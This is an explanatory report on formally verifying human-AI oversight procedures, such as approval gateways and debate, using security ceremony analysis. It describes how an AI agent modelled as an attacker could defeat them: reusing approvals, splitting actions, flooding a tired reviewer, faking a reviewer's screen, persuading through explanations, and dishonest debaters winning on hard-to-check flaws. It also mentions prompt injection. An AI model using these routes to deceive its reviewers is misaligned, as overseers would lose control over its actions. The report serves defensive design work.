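# Formal Analysis of Human-AI Oversight Procedures with Fallible People

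## Security ceremonies and the human roles in AI oversight

Ceremony analysis is a branch of computer security that studies procedures involving both people and computers, such as logging in to a bank or passing through a ticket gate. It looks for ways these procedures can fail even when every machine works correctly. Carl Ellison, a security researcher, set out the idea in a 2007 paper, *Ceremony Design and Analysis*. Supervision of AI systems now depends on similar procedures, in which a person approves an AI agent's next action, checks its work afterwards, or decides which of two models has argued better. The safety of each procedure is limited by how well the person performs that role.

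### A sound protocol and a stolen password

Ellison's example concerns HTTPS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between a web browser and a website. Radke, Boyd and colleagues (2011) retell it in *Ceremony Analysis*. The victim's computer already holds the key of a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for which encryption key belongs to which web address. An attacker sends the victim a link that contains the name of a real site, such as a bank, and the address of a machine the attacker controls. The victim's software displays only the name, which the victim recognises and clicks.

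The computer now opens an HTTPS connection to the attacker's machine. The certificate passes the check because the attacker has a valid certificate for the attacker's own address. The attacker's machine opens a second HTTPS connection to the bank and relays everything between the two. When the victim types a login and password, the attacker's machine decrypts them, keeps a copy, encrypts them again and sends them to the bank, so the attacker now has access to the account.

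HTTPS worked correctly both times. Nobody outside could read or alter either connection, and each certificate matched the address at the far end. But the victim meant to reach the bank and the computer connected to somewhere else, and HTTPS cannot compare the two. It seems unfair to put all the blame on the victim, who never saw the address, but displaying it might not help much. Ellison asked whether people would know in advance which address goes with which name. In an earlier study, Radke and three co-workers had people log their security decisions during a week of web use. Browsers had already begun to display extra certificate information for this sort of purpose, but no participant based a decision on it.

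### What it means to verify a protocol

A security protocol is a fixed exchange of messages between parties that aims to keep a stated property true despite an attacker. The property might be that a password stays secret, or it might concern identity. In *Modeling Human Errors in Security Protocols*, Basin, Radomirović and Schmid (2016) use the identity property that whenever one party completes a run with another, the other actually took part, and did so recently.

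Verifying a protocol means proving that the property holds in every possible run, including those nobody thought to test. The analyst writes down what each party sends and receives, then adds an attacker. The standard choice is the Dolev-Yao adversary, who controls the network and can read, block and forge messages but cannot break the cryptography. Each possible run is a trace, a recorded sequence of actions. One method, due to Lawrence Paulson, uses induction. The analyst shows that the property holds at the start and that no further step can break it. Programs such as Tamarin automate much of the work, and when a property fails they can produce a trace that violates it. In a separate tradition, which Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway began in 1993, analysts prove that anyone able to break the protocol could also solve a mathematical problem that experts think is too hard to solve.

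A proof holds only for the model, and models often misrepresent people or leave them out. In *X-Men*, a paper on mistakes in ticketing and login systems, Sempreboni and Viganò criticize a "black&white" view in which the attacker may do anything within the attacker's powers, while everyone else, human or computer, follows the specification exactly. Real users fit neither description. Often the user does not appear in the model at all. In *A Proposed Framework for Analysing Security Ceremonies*, Carlos, Martina and colleagues (2012) observe that analysts routinely assume users will behave as expected and rarely write the assumption down.

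The omission of people is understandable. Computers run protocols, and a computer's behaviour is fairly easy to express in mathematical notation because someone has already written its program, while a person might do an enormous range of things. But the omission has consequences. Carlos and colleagues give the example of a browser that receives a certificate it cannot trace to any authority it trusts. Most browsers at the time asked the user whether to accept it anyway. Proofs about the underlying protocol assume that the right keys are already in place, and a user who clicks "accept" can make that assumption false. The proofs do not cover the click because it happens between a person and a screen.

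A security proof can include the user and still miss attacks that exploit how people behave. In 2008, Gajek and colleagues published a login protocol with a proof that covered the human. The server sends a picture, and the user types a password only after checking that the picture is the familiar one. The proof models the user as a function that takes in a picture and returns true or false. Radke and colleagues described ways the protocol could fail even if the mathematics is correct. On a slow connection, people may type their password before the picture has loaded. An attacker could send a grey box with a red cross in it, which many people would take for a failed download. A user who has never heard of the protocol will not notice that the picture is missing, so the attacker may not need to send one. These arguments are plausible, though Radke and colleagues did not test them on users.

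### Bringing the person inside

Ellison's remedy was to analyze the whole ceremony, meaning a protocol extended to include people, screens, speech and physical objects. He credits the name to Jesse Walker. He wrote in the abstract, reproduced in Shostack + Friends' October 2007 blog post *Ceremony Design and Analysis*, "What is out-of-band to a protocol is in-band to a ceremony." Out-of-band here means anything that happens outside the protocol's own messages. In a ceremony, people are nodes alongside the computers, and the channels include screens, conversations and key cards that one person hands to another. Analysts can then apply variants of the techniques they already use on protocols. Ellison also made a stronger claim, that some secure protocols imply ceremonies that nobody can make secure. If he is right, telling users to be careful will not always be enough, and somebody will have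 to redesign the protocol.

Human nodes pose a separate difficulty because a programmer decides how a computer will respond to a message, but the analyst has to observe people to learn how they will respond. Ellison described modelling human memory and processing as the major work still to do, and thought experimental psychologists or cognitive scientists should do the definitive research. One commenter on the blog objected that this treats behaviour as an individual matter and ignores its social setting.

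Radke and colleagues reported that the field had made little progress by 2011. They looked at HTTPS, chip-and-PIN card payments and Opera Mini, a phone browser that displayed the padlock symbol even though Opera's own servers decrypted the traffic on its way to the bank. They also noted that a ceremony is a protocol in a particular context of use, so the same protocol in a new context is a new ceremony and needs a new analysis. *Layered Analysis of Security Ceremonies* (Bella and Coles-Kemp, 2012) addressed the social side with a five-layer model that runs from the network through the operating system and the screen to the user's attitude towards a service and the influence of society. In the same year, Carlos and colleagues added a human to Paulson's method, with separate events for a computer displaying something, a person typing something and one person telling another. They had proved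 more than 80 technical lemmas about this framework but had yet to verify a ceremony with it, and they knew of no major formal work by anyone else.

More usable tools came later. Basin and colleagues presented what they describe as the first formal model of human error in security protocols. In this model, an error is any departure from the person's assigned steps, whatever the reason. Earlier proofs had assumed an infallible user, meaning one who never departs from those steps. Sempreboni and Viganò applied a related idea to the Oyster card, which passengers on London's trains touch on a reader at the start and end of a journey. A passenger who touches in with one card and out with another can be charged two maximum fares, even with no attacker involved.

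### The jobs people hold in AI oversight

An oversight procedure is a set of steps by which people, with or without AI help, check or decide on what an AI system does. The law sometimes requires human oversight, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. They add that to intervene, an overseer needs enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to act on it. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, find human judgement at every stage, from the data and preferences that shape a model to the auditing of finished systems. These jobs are rather different, and each involves a different assumption about the person doing it.

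Approving actions is perhaps the most familiar role. An AI agent is a model that can act, for instance by running commands on a computer, and the reviewer approves or rejects an action before it happens. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention. The role depends on the reviewer reading each request, recognising dangerous commands, and giving the sixtieth request as much care as the first. It also depends on the text on the screen matching what the computer will actually do.

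Figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) cast doubt on the assumption that people review requests with steady care. Users approved 97% of requests, which proves little alone, since most commands are harmless. But in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request partway through the session, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Engineers working on their own systems might do better than the testers, who had nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic was making the case for a change to its product. In August 2026, the company made the automated check the default on most of its individual and team plans. Requests still return to users when the agent cannot get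 past repeated blocks, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Auditing starts after something has looked suspicious. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes using automated filters to monitor an AI system that might be working against its operators. The institute expects that people will have to confirm any costly response. An auditor may see a long stream of cases that are nearly all fine, and must stay alert for the rare one that is not. The code may be unfamiliar, and some of the material may be too sensitive for the auditor to see, which would mean judging an edited version. The auditor also never sees anything the filters miss.

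During training, people rate a model's outputs by saying which answers they prefer, and developers use those preferences to adjust the model. This assumes that an answer has some real quality and that ratings track it. The assumption is weakest where the model knows more than the rater, such as when the rater cannot tell from reading a piece of code whether it will run. A mistaken rating also has wider effects than a single bad approval, because the model learns from it. If raters consistently prefer answers that merely sound right, training will produce more of them. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) ask what ratings measure at all, given that irrelevant alternatives can shift people's preferences.

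Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI on work they cannot easily judge unaided. In debate, one such method, two AI debaters argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. The hope is that each debater will point out flaws in the other's case that the judge would have missed. Debate therefore assumes that the judge can tell which side has the better argument, even if the judge could not answer the question alone. UK AISI recounts earlier studies with human participants in which dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws were too hard to find.

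A person can also have a smaller part in a debate, answering only the simpler questions that the debaters reach by repeatedly breaking down a large one. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, considers how reliable those answers must be. His candidate assumption is that people are wrong on only a small fraction of questions, although nobody knows which ones. Occasional random mistakes are tolerable because one can ask again. But asking again does not correct a mistake that people make predictably on a certain kind of question, and a dishonest debater has an incentive to steer the debate towards such questions.

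### From ticket gates to debates

An analyst could model any of these jobs as a role in a ceremony, because in each one a person starts with certain knowledge, receives something on a screen and sends something back. Very little published work does this. The nearest case seems to be *User Identification Procedures with Human Mutations*, in which Quamara and Viganò (2025) analysed an AI receptionist intended for the Rome headquarters of the Italian postal company. Visitors scan a code and follow a link in an email, and the analysis covers what happens when they get these steps wrong. But the visitors are only trying to enter the building and have no role in supervising the receptionist. In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) formally define human approval for agent actions, remark that the subject has had little formal treatment, and name ceremony analysis as related work.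 No one appears to have published a ceremony verification of a debate or any other scalable-oversight protocol.

It is unclear whether methods built for banking and ticketing can find the failures in a procedure where the person contributes only a judgement. At a ticket gate the right action is plain, and a passenger who touches out with the wrong card has visibly departed from the procedure. But a debate judge can read both sides and vote as instructed and still pick the wrong winner.

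## Writing an oversight procedure as a formal ceremony

An analyst can test a procedure only after writing it down precisely enough for a program to follow. For a ceremony, the analyst must specify who the parties are, what each does, which channels connect them, what each knows at the start, what the procedure should guarantee, and who may misbehave. A careless choice about any of these can hide a failure in the procedure.

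The example here is a very simple oversight procedure in which a human approves an AI agent's action. The agent A sends a proposed action m and an explanation e to a gateway G, a trusted program that carries out an action only after approval. G shows both to the reviewer H, who also gave the agent its task. H answers OK, and G executes m. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) analysed a more elaborate system with the same structure, in which the user's phone signs each approval. The simpler version here is a hand-written illustration that no tool has checked.

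### Parties, scripts and channels

The main question in naming the parties is how finely to divide them. *Actor Network Procedures as Psi-calculi for Security Ceremonies* (Prisacariu, 2014) describes a bank login in which the customer, her computer and her bank card are separate nodes. The card reader is another node, and it acts as a unit with the card once the card is inserted. Keyboards and displays are the channels. For the approval procedure, it seems wise to include in A everything that could fall under the AI's control. Kodathala and colleagues count the model, its context, its tools, the software that runs it and the underlying machine. For now, G includes the reviewer's screen, which is a strong assumption.

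Each party then gets a role script, the ordered list of what it sends, receives and knows at the start. In the format that Basin and colleagues used in their 2016 paper on human error, a script is a sequence of events. A Start event gives the party's initial knowledge, a Fresh event means that it makes up a new random value, and Send and Receive events cover the rest. H's script is short:

`Start(H, r), Receive(H, secure, G, ⟨n, m, e⟩), Send(H, secure, G, OK)`

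H begins with a request r, which is whatever H asked the agent to do. H then receives a number, an action and an explanation from G, and sends back OK. The number n is new for each proposal, so that two proposals of the same action remain distinct. The whole procedure looks like this:

| Step | From | To | Channel | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | G | insecure | m, e |
| 2 | G | H | secure | n, m, e |
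| 3 | H | G | secure | OK |
| 4 | G | | | G executes m |

An H who follows the current script perfectly will approve everything, because the script has no step where H decides whether to approve. The simplest repair is to put a condition on the final event, so that H sends OK only if m fits the request r and otherwise stops.

Mödersheim, Lund and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cryptographic Choreographies* that the popular "Alice-and-Bob" notation, which lists who sends what to whom, describes one ideal run from start to finish. The existing formal versions have no branches, so they cannot express a refusal. The paper's language adds branching on a condition, and also free choice for when the analyst does not want to formalize how a participant decides. An analyst could use either for H, but with a condition H always judges correctly, while with free choice H might approve anything.

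The channels also need exact rules, and *A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication* (Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer, 2015) gives them for four types. On an insecure channel, the adversary can read, block, change and forge messages. On an authentic channel, the adversary can read a message but can't change it or its apparent sender. A confidential channel hides the content of messages, but the adversary can send its own under a false name. A secure channel is both authentic and confidential. Even on the last three, the adversary can deliver an old message again, so a secure channel can carry a single OK from H to G twice.

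Calling a channel secure is also a claim about the world. If the link from G to H is secure, the AI cannot change what appears on the screen, and somebody should check whether this is true of the actual screen.

The next step is to specify what each party knows at the start. H knows the request r, A knows it too, and G knows who H is. If a party knows too little, it may be unable to carry out its script. If it knows too much, the model may leave out a problem that people have to solve in practice. For example, in their 2016 paper, Basin and colleagues model a bank customer who has written the details of a payment on paper and compares them with a display. They remark that this assumes the note reflects what the customer wants and that the customer will not misread it. A reviewer has a harder task, because people tend to ask an agent for an outcome ("clean up this folder") and then have to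 judge commands they did not write.

People in these models can send, receive, compare, join and split messages, and think up random values, but they cannot encrypt anything without a computer. Their memory is unlimited, which is unrealistic but has little effect on the results, because the protocols in the 2015 paper never require a person to remember more than three items plus some names.

### Rules, goals and runs

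Tamarin, the program that will search for failures, needs the scripts in a form called multiset rewriting. The state of the whole system is a collection of facts, such as "G is waiting for an answer about proposal n". It is a multiset because the same fact can occur in it more than once. A rule removes some facts, adds others and writes a label into the trace. Each event in a role script becomes a rule. G's last step could look like this:

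`[Waiting(G, n, m), Received(H, G, OK)] —Executed(m, n)→ [Done(G, n, m)]`

Under this rule, if G is waiting for an answer about action m under number n, and an OK from H has arrived over the secure channel, G may execute m. If it does, the trace records the execution and G marks the proposal as done. Firing the rule removes both facts on its left side, so G cannot reuse the same waiting proposal. Other facts are permanent, including anything the adversary learns. No rule ever has to fire, so some runs stop halfway and others interleave dozens of proposals.

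The goals are statements about labels. Suppose that the trace gains Asked(r) when H starts with request r, Shown(m, n) when G displays a proposal, and Approved(m, n) when H answers OK to it. Writing "@k" for "at point k in the trace", the three goals are:

| Goal | In words | For every m, n and k, in every trace |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | G executes only actions that it showed to H and that H then approved | Executed(m, n)@k ⇒ ∃ n′, i, j: Shown(m, n′)@i ∧ Approved(m, n′)@j ∧ i < j < k |
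| Intent | G executes only actions that match what H asked for | Executed(m, n)@k ⇒ ∃ r, i: Asked(r)@i ∧ i < k ∧ Fits(m, r) |
| Single use | One approval permits one execution | Executed(m, n)@k ⇒ (∃ j: Approved(m, n)@j ∧ j < k) ∧ ¬(∃ m′, k′: Executed(m′, n)@k′ ∧ k′ ≠ k) |

Agreement concerns which action H approved and doesn't use the numbers. Single use needs them because, without numbers, a run in which H approves the same payment twice and G correctly makes it twice looks much like one in which G makes two payments on one approval. The single-use formula requires each execution to have an approval with the same number, and forbids G to execute anything else under that number.

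Intent is the difficult goal because it depends on the relation Fits. For a bank transfer, Fits can mean "is identical to", and the goal then resembles message authentication, a standard property under which the server accepts a message from a person only if that person sent it. For an open-ended task, the analyst has to decide which actions fit which requests and write those decisions into the model. Tamarin can then check whether the procedure allows actions that don't fit, but not whether the analyst's decisions were right.

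Published work mostly addresses the other two goals. Kodathala and colleagues list seven properties for an approval system. One requires that whatever executes is exactly what the user's device signed, and another that each approval causes at most one execution. They used Tamarin to prove both under three hypotheses, one of which is that the software drawing the approval screen is honest. None of the seven requires the action to match what the user asked for, and they explicitly exclude the case where a person knowingly approves a harmful action that was displayed truthfully.

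A gateway that never executes anything satisfies all three goals, so an analyst must also show that at least one run finishes with an approved execution. The 2015 paper by Basin and colleagues defines a protocol as providing a channel only if some run delivers a message and no run breaks the security condition. Breckenridge and colleagues have a similar requirement, called completeness, that the service must accept an honest person's approval. Checking that a run can finish also catches typing errors. If G sends three items and H's script expects two, the procedure cannot run, and Mödersheim and colleagues warn that the tool may then miss an attack on the real system.

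There are infinitely many runs, so Tamarin cannot try them one at a time. Instead, it works backwards from a supposed failure. To test agreement, it assumes that a trace contains Executed(m, n) without a matching approval, then looks for rules that could have produced that label. Only G's last step could, and that step needs an OK to have arrived from H. Tamarin opens a branch for each place the OK might have come from, and each branch has further facts to explain. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no such run exists and the goal holds for any number of proposals handled at once. If a branch can be filled in completely, the result is an attack trace, a run that breaks the goal whether or not anyone intended it.

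Sometimes the search never ends. No method can answer every question of this kind automatically, so users have traditionally guided Tamarin with intermediate results or hints about which branch to try. AI now does some of this work. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026) describes a program that learns by trial and error to choose Tamarin's next proof step, using a method inspired by the game-playing system AlphaZero. It proved properties that Tamarin's default strategies could not prove without human hints, and its proofs were consistently shorter than those produced with the hints. In *MASTA* (2026), a team of language-model agents turns an ordinary description of a protocol into a Tamarin model. One agent writes the security goals, and another reads Tamarin's results and sends faulty parts back for correction. This should let far more people use the method, but someone still has to check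 that the model describes the procedure people actually follow, because Tamarin cannot check this.

### The AI as the attacker

The last step is to decide who may misbehave. In the 2015 model, a dishonest party can hand everything it knows to the adversary, and the adversary can rewrite that party's memory and choose its supposedly random values. The 2016 paper by Basin and colleagues models a corrupted computer more simply, by deleting its script and treating everything it would have sent or received as traffic on the insecure network. This suits A rather well because an AI agent does not follow a fixed script, so deleting one loses little.

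A is now part of the Dolev-Yao adversary. It can propose any action with any explanation, in any order and as often as it likes. It can wait for one approval and then try to use it for a different action. Kodathala and colleagues give their agent the same freedom and also let it flood the user with requests, split one action into smaller pieces, or open many sessions at once.

This does not mean that the analyst believes the AI is malicious. Breckenridge and colleagues mention that an agent could become adversarial through misalignment or through prompt injection, in which text that the agent reads contains instructions that take over its behaviour. They also argue for assuming the worst about the user's computer, because people are building agents into every kind of machine and language models can find unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers. Assuming an adversary also covers innocent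 mistakes, since the adversary could have sent the same mistaken proposal.

A proof against such an adversary therefore holds whatever the AI's goals are and however clever it is, provided that the cryptography and the gateway are secure. An attack trace is harder to interpret. It may depend on timing that no real system would achieve, or on the AI sharing everything it knows with an outsider on the network, because the model treats the two as one attacker.

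The model's largest omission is persuasion. The explanation e is just a symbol, so H's rule fires under the same conditions whichever e the adversary chooses to send. A real reviewer might refuse to delete a database and then agree after reading that it is a leftover test copy. No rule in the procedure describes that change of mind. Basin and colleagues deliberately leave such things out, since they define human error without considering a person's reasons.

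An analyst who wants to include persuasion has to build it into the model of the reviewer. The crudest way is to use an untrained human, who may do anything possible in the model, including whatever an attacker asks. This covers every reviewer whom an AI could persuade, but it assumes that any explanation works on anyone. The designer of a real system can also try to weaken the explanation's influence. Kodathala and colleagues have the gateway generate the approval screen from the action itself and put the agent's own words in a box marked as untrusted. This prevents the AI from misdescribing the action in the trusted part of the screen, but a good argument in the box, which might even be true, can still persuade the reviewer.

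The model also omits fatigue. Even if the adversary sends a thousand requests, H reads the last one as carefully as the first. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment did not stay equally careful throughout.

### A reviewer whose screen the AI can reach

So far we have assumed that G's screen is trustworthy, but in practice the reviewer often works on the same computer as the agent. Researchers on internet voting faced this problem long before it arose with AI agents. In *Secure End-to-End Communication in Remote Internet Voting*, a thesis that took its questions from a Swiss government voting project, Schläpfer (2016) points out that a compromised computer's screen may not faithfully show what the computer is sending and receiving.

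Basin and colleagues worked out in 2015 exactly what a person can still achieve in that situation. Their setting has an honest person, an honest remote server, a compromised computer and, possibly, a small device that the person trusts, which could be anything from a smart-card reader to a printed sheet of codes. The person cannot reach the server directly. Every link to or from the compromised computer is insecure, and all other links are secure. The question is which links have to exist before some protocol can do the job. For messages with arbitrary content, the answers are:

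| What the person wants | What has to exist |
|---|---|
| To send a message that the server can be sure came from her | A route from her to the server; a link in at least one direction between her and the device; at least one link into the device and one out of it |
| To send a message secretly | A link from her to the device, and a route from the device to the server |
| To receive a message that she can be sure came from the server | The same as in the first row, but with a route from the server to her |
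| To receive a message secretly | A link from the device to her, and a route from the server to the device |

A route may pass through the compromised computer. If the person has no link to a trusted device and starts with no secrets, she can communicate neither authentically nor confidentially. The proofs cover every possible protocol in this setting, so they are useful for ruling out bad designs early.

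Authenticity requires surprisingly little. In one of the paper's examples, the device has a small display and takes its input from the compromised computer. The person types a message into the computer, which passes it to the device. The device shows the message with a short code, which it calculates from the message and a secret key shared with the server. If the message is right, the person types the code into the computer, which sends the message and code to the server. The computer sees both, but it cannot substitute another message because it cannot calculate the matching code. Tamarin confirmed that the server can rely on such a message. This arrangement cannot keep the message secret, because the person has to type it into a computer that leaks.

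The result can be applied to the approval procedure by hand. Let G be the server and the compromised computer be the one on the reviewer's desk, which the AI can now influence. G has to show H which action is waiting, and H has to send back an approval that G can trust. Neither is possible without a separate device. The AI can show H a harmless action while G waits for an answer about a harmful one, and encrypting the connection between the computer and G does not help, because the AI deceives H at the screen. A device with a display that the AI cannot alter makes both possible, even if all its data arrives through the compromised computer. The device would show the action with a code that depends on both n and m, and H would type the code instead of OK.

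People who already share secrets with the server are an exception. If H and G both know two random values that nobody else knows, H can send one of them to stand for the other without a device. Basin and colleagues think this is of marginal practical interest, because each value works only once and people would normally read it from a printed sheet, which already counts as a device. A reviewer's secret code for "approved" would prove that H had approved something, but a compromised screen could still have shown H the wrong action.

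Breckenridge and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion for AI agents. They prove that no protocol can guarantee genuine human approval if the only parties are a person, a computer the agent controls and the service that carries out the action. The protocol also needs a trusted entity outside the agent's reach, which could be a bank branch that the person visits. A trusted device must, among other things, be able to prove that it generated its own keys, presumably because an agent could otherwise register a key of its own. They find that authenticator apps and hardware wallets, which hold cryptocurrency keys, generally fail their requirements.

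These results show when a sound procedure can exist, but the positive ones assume that the person follows every step correctly. H has to read the small display, compare it with the request and decline to type the code if they differ. The AI can also block messages at will, so no device can guarantee that an approval ever arrives.

### Interactions that are not messages

The models so far treat every contact between parties as a message that one sends and another receives, possibly much later. Ellison's ceremonies also include physical objects that people hand to one another, and a handover is awkward to describe as a message. When a voter gives a paper ballot to an official, the ballot leaves the voter's possession at the same moment it enters the official's, and nobody can keep a copy or deliver it twice.

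Fila and Radomirović (2024), in *Nothing is Out-of-Band*, developed a framework for such cases. It brings existing methods for protocols and for ceremonies into one formalism and allows synchronous interactions, which are single events involving any finite number of parties. A synchronous event changes the state of everyone involved at once, whereas in the 2015 model each step of a protocol may change the state of only one party, and after the initial setup information can pass between parties only through one of the four channels. Fila and Radomirović use a short voting ceremony to show how to express models from their framework in Tamarin.

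The framework allows parties of various types, so an analyst could probably bring the surroundings of a procedure into the model by treating a key card, a sealed envelope or a locked room as a party. Suppose that a company lets an agent change a live system only after two reviewers insert their key cards together. If the analyst models this rule as two messages, the model includes runs in which one card arrives an hour after the other, or in which the same person presents both, and the analyst has to exclude them by hand. Modeling the rule as one event involving two people, two cards and a gateway avoids these runs, but the analyst then needs some reason to believe that the card readers enforce these conditions.

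The simple approval procedure is probably better modeled with separate messages for displaying a request and answering it. A reviewer may answer several minutes after the request appears, and a single event for both would leave out anything the agent did in between.

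## Modelling people who follow no rules or only a few

So far, the reviewer in the approval procedure has either judged every action correctly or approved anything. The 2016 paper by Basin and colleagues covers some cases between these extremes. Its method lets an analyst find out how little a person has to know for a protocol to stay secure. For example, a bank can't expect all its customers to learn every step of its login procedure, but it can tell them to keep their passwords secret, and it would like to know whether that is enough to keep the login secure.

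### From infallible to untrained

An infallible person always follows the role script. A fallible person may follow it or depart from it by mistake, so more runs of the protocol become possible. Basin and colleagues count one person as more fallible than another if the first allows every run that the second allows, plus some extra ones. Many pairs of people can't be ranked this way, because each can make a mistake that the other cannot.

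The ranking saves a lot of work because a security goal is a claim about every possible run. A goal that holds with one person therefore also holds with anyone who allows only a subset of the same runs. The untrained human, who may do anything, allows the most runs, so a goal that holds with the untrained human holds with everyone the model can describe. If a protocol fails with an infallible user, training people to follow the script perfectly will not fix it.

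An analyst can model people between the infallible human and the untrained human by adding specified mistakes to the former, which gives a skilled human, or by ruling out some of the latter's behaviour, which gives a rule-based human. Both ideas come from the psychologist James Reason, who distinguished between acting from practised habit and following rules of the form "in situation X, do Y". Basin and colleagues concentrate on rule-based humans because most users of everyday protocols are not experts and have never seen the script.

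The untrained human needs only three kinds of rule, which have the same form as the rules for machines:

| What the person does | Rule |
|---|---|
| Makes up a new value | `[Fr(x)] —Fresh(H, ⟨t, x⟩)→ [!HK(H, ⟨t, x⟩)]` |
| Sends something they know | `[!HK(H, ⟨t, x⟩)] —Send(H, ins, P, ⟨t, x⟩)→ [Out_ins(⟨H, P, ⟨t, x⟩⟩)]` |
| Receives something | `[In_ins(⟨P, H, ⟨t, x⟩⟩)] —Receive(H, ins, P, ⟨t, x⟩)→ [!HK(H, ⟨t, x⟩)]` |

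`Fr(x)` supplies a value that nobody has used before. `!HK(H, ⟨t, x⟩)` means that H knows x, and the exclamation mark makes the fact permanent, so the person never forgets anything. The tag t records what the person takes x to be, such as a password or a username. The `Out` and `In` facts are messages to and from another party P. The rules in the table are for an insecure channel, and the full model repeats the second and third rules for authentic, confidential and secure channels.

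None of these rules refers to a step of the script. An untrained person can give a password to a stranger before the protocol has begun, or confirm a payment without looking at it. So no protocol can keep secret anything an untrained person knows, because the adversary can always ask for it.

The analysis tests one person at a time, who may be infallible, untrained or rule-based. The model also allows any number of other people, all untrained, whom the adversary can trick into helping.

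### Four guidelines

A rule-based human is an untrained human who never breaks certain guidelines. Formally, each guideline is a condition on traces, and Tamarin ignores every trace that violates it. The paper defines four:

| Guideline | Condition, for every l, P, M, x and R | Everyday reading |
|---|---|---|
| NoTell(H, tag) | Send(H, l, P, M) ⇒ ⟨tag, x⟩ ∉ M | Never give this to anyone |
| NoTellExcept(H, tag, rtag) | Send(H, l, P, M) ∧ ⟨tag, x⟩ ∈ M ∧ InitK(H, ⟨rtag, R⟩) ⇒ P = R ∧ l ∈ {sec, conf} | Give this only to R, and only in private |
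| NoGet(H, tag) | Receive(H, l, P, M) ⇒ ⟨tag, x⟩ ∉ M | Never accept this from anyone |
| ICompare(H, tag) | Receive(H, l, P, M) ∧ ⟨tag, x⟩ ∈ M ⇒ InitK(H, ⟨tag, x⟩) | Whenever you are shown this, check it against what you had in mind |

Here M is a whole message, l is the type of channel, and "sec" and "conf" stand for secure and confidential. `InitK` labels what the person knows at the start. The expression ⟨tag, x⟩ ∈ M means that H can pick out from M an item x with that tag.

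NoTell suits a private key, which its owner should never reveal. It is too strict for a password, which people have to enter somewhere, so NoTellExcept allows one trusted recipient. The paper's example for NoGet is a link to a software update. Attackers often disguise malicious programs as updates, so a careful person refuses all such links and uses the updater built into the software. Under ICompare, a person who sees payment details checks them against the payment they meant to make. If the two differ, they ignore the whole message.

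Basin and colleagues offer the four guidelines as examples and expect analysts to think of others. They chose these four partly because the set covers sending, receiving and comparing. Each guideline also applies at all times, so a person can follow it without knowing which step of the procedure comes next.

### A password typed in the wrong place

Mohammad Mannan and Paul van Oorschot designed MP-Auth, a login protocol for people who don't trust the computer they are using. The user types the password into a personal device, such as a phone, so that the computer never has access to it. An earlier proof of a simplified version merged the person and the device into a single role, so it could not represent the mistake of typing the password somewhere else.

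Basin and colleagues separate the two. A person H types the name of a server S into a computer P, which contacts S. S replies with its identity and a new random number. P passes both to a device D, which displays the identity. If it is the right server, H types a username and password into D. D then generates its own random number and encrypts it so that only S can read it. D also encrypts the username and password with a key computed from both numbers, and P relays both encrypted messages to S. Finally, S proves to D that it received D's number, and D displays "success".

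The adversary controls P, while the device D is honest. The main goal is entity authentication, which means that whenever the server S accepts a login from the human H, H did something after S began its part. Tamarin proves this for an infallible human and finds an attack on an untrained one, who types the password on P before S has become active. Because D holds no secret of its own, the adversary can then use the password alone to produce every message that S expects, while H and D do nothing.

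One guideline fixes this. Tamarin proves that the login is secure for anyone who obeys NoTellExcept(H, 'pw', 'D'), which means entering the password only on the device, no matter what else they do. This is encouraging for designers, because most people could remember the instruction "only ever type your password into your phone".

### The OK button

After logging in, H enters an instruction m, such as a payment, on the computer, which sends it to the server. The server encrypts m, together with a new random number, and sends it back for the device to display. H presses OK on the device, and the device returns a value calculated from m and the number. The server then accepts m as H's instruction. Basin and colleagues assume for this stage that the login went properly, so "untrained" covers only what H does afterwards.

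The goal now is message authentication, so the server must accept m from H only if H sent it. An infallible human reads the display and presses OK only if it shows the right instruction. If the human is untrained, the adversary can send the server its own instruction m′, the device displays m′, and the human presses OK without reading it.

None of the four guidelines, alone or in combination, prevents this attack while still allowing the protocol to finish. In the attack trace, the person's only action is to send OK to the device. NoGet and ICompare restrict only what a person receives, and this person receives nothing. Forbidding the person to send other things, such as passwords, makes no difference. NoTell(H, 'OK') stops the attack, but it also stops the person from confirming anything, so no payment can go through. NoTellExcept could restrict OK to one recipient. If that recipient is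 the device, the attack still works, and if it is some other party the person knows, the protocol can never finish.

A rule that H must not press OK until the device has displayed H's own instruction would work. The four guidelines cannot express this rule because it concerns the order of two particular steps. The negative result therefore depends partly on the choice of guidelines, and an analyst who allowed rules about order could obtain a proof. But the person would then have to learn the part of the script that people tend to skip.

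Basin and colleagues changed the protocol instead. Their device displays the instruction with a new, unpredictable short code, and the person confirms by typing in the code. The protocol still fails with an untrained human, who can copy the code and ignore the instruction. But if the person follows the rule ICompare(H, 'm'), Tamarin proves message authentication.

The code helps because H can learn it only by receiving the message that contains it, whereas anyone can press OK at any time. That message also contains the instruction, so a person who obeys ICompare has to check the instruction before they can use the code.

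This argument assumes that the display is a single message, which the person either accepts or ignores as a whole. On a real screen, people can read the six digits and nothing else, and the paper acknowledges that some users will. Tamarin cannot check the claim that the code makes people more attentive, because that is a claim about psychology. The proof does establish that the code gives a person who conscientiously checks things something to check.

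Some approval procedures still in use don't account for this difference. *Formal modelling and verifying eIDAS multi-factor authentication with interface-based threat analysis* (Paier, Van Eeden and Miculan, 2026) examines the ways of logging in with Italy's electronic identity card. In one of them, the user enters a username and password on a computer, receives a notification on a phone, and approves the login by typing the phone app's PIN. An attacker who has the username and password can wait until the user starts to log in and then quickly start a second login. The app replaces the first notification with an identical-looking one for the second login, and the user approves the attacker's login.

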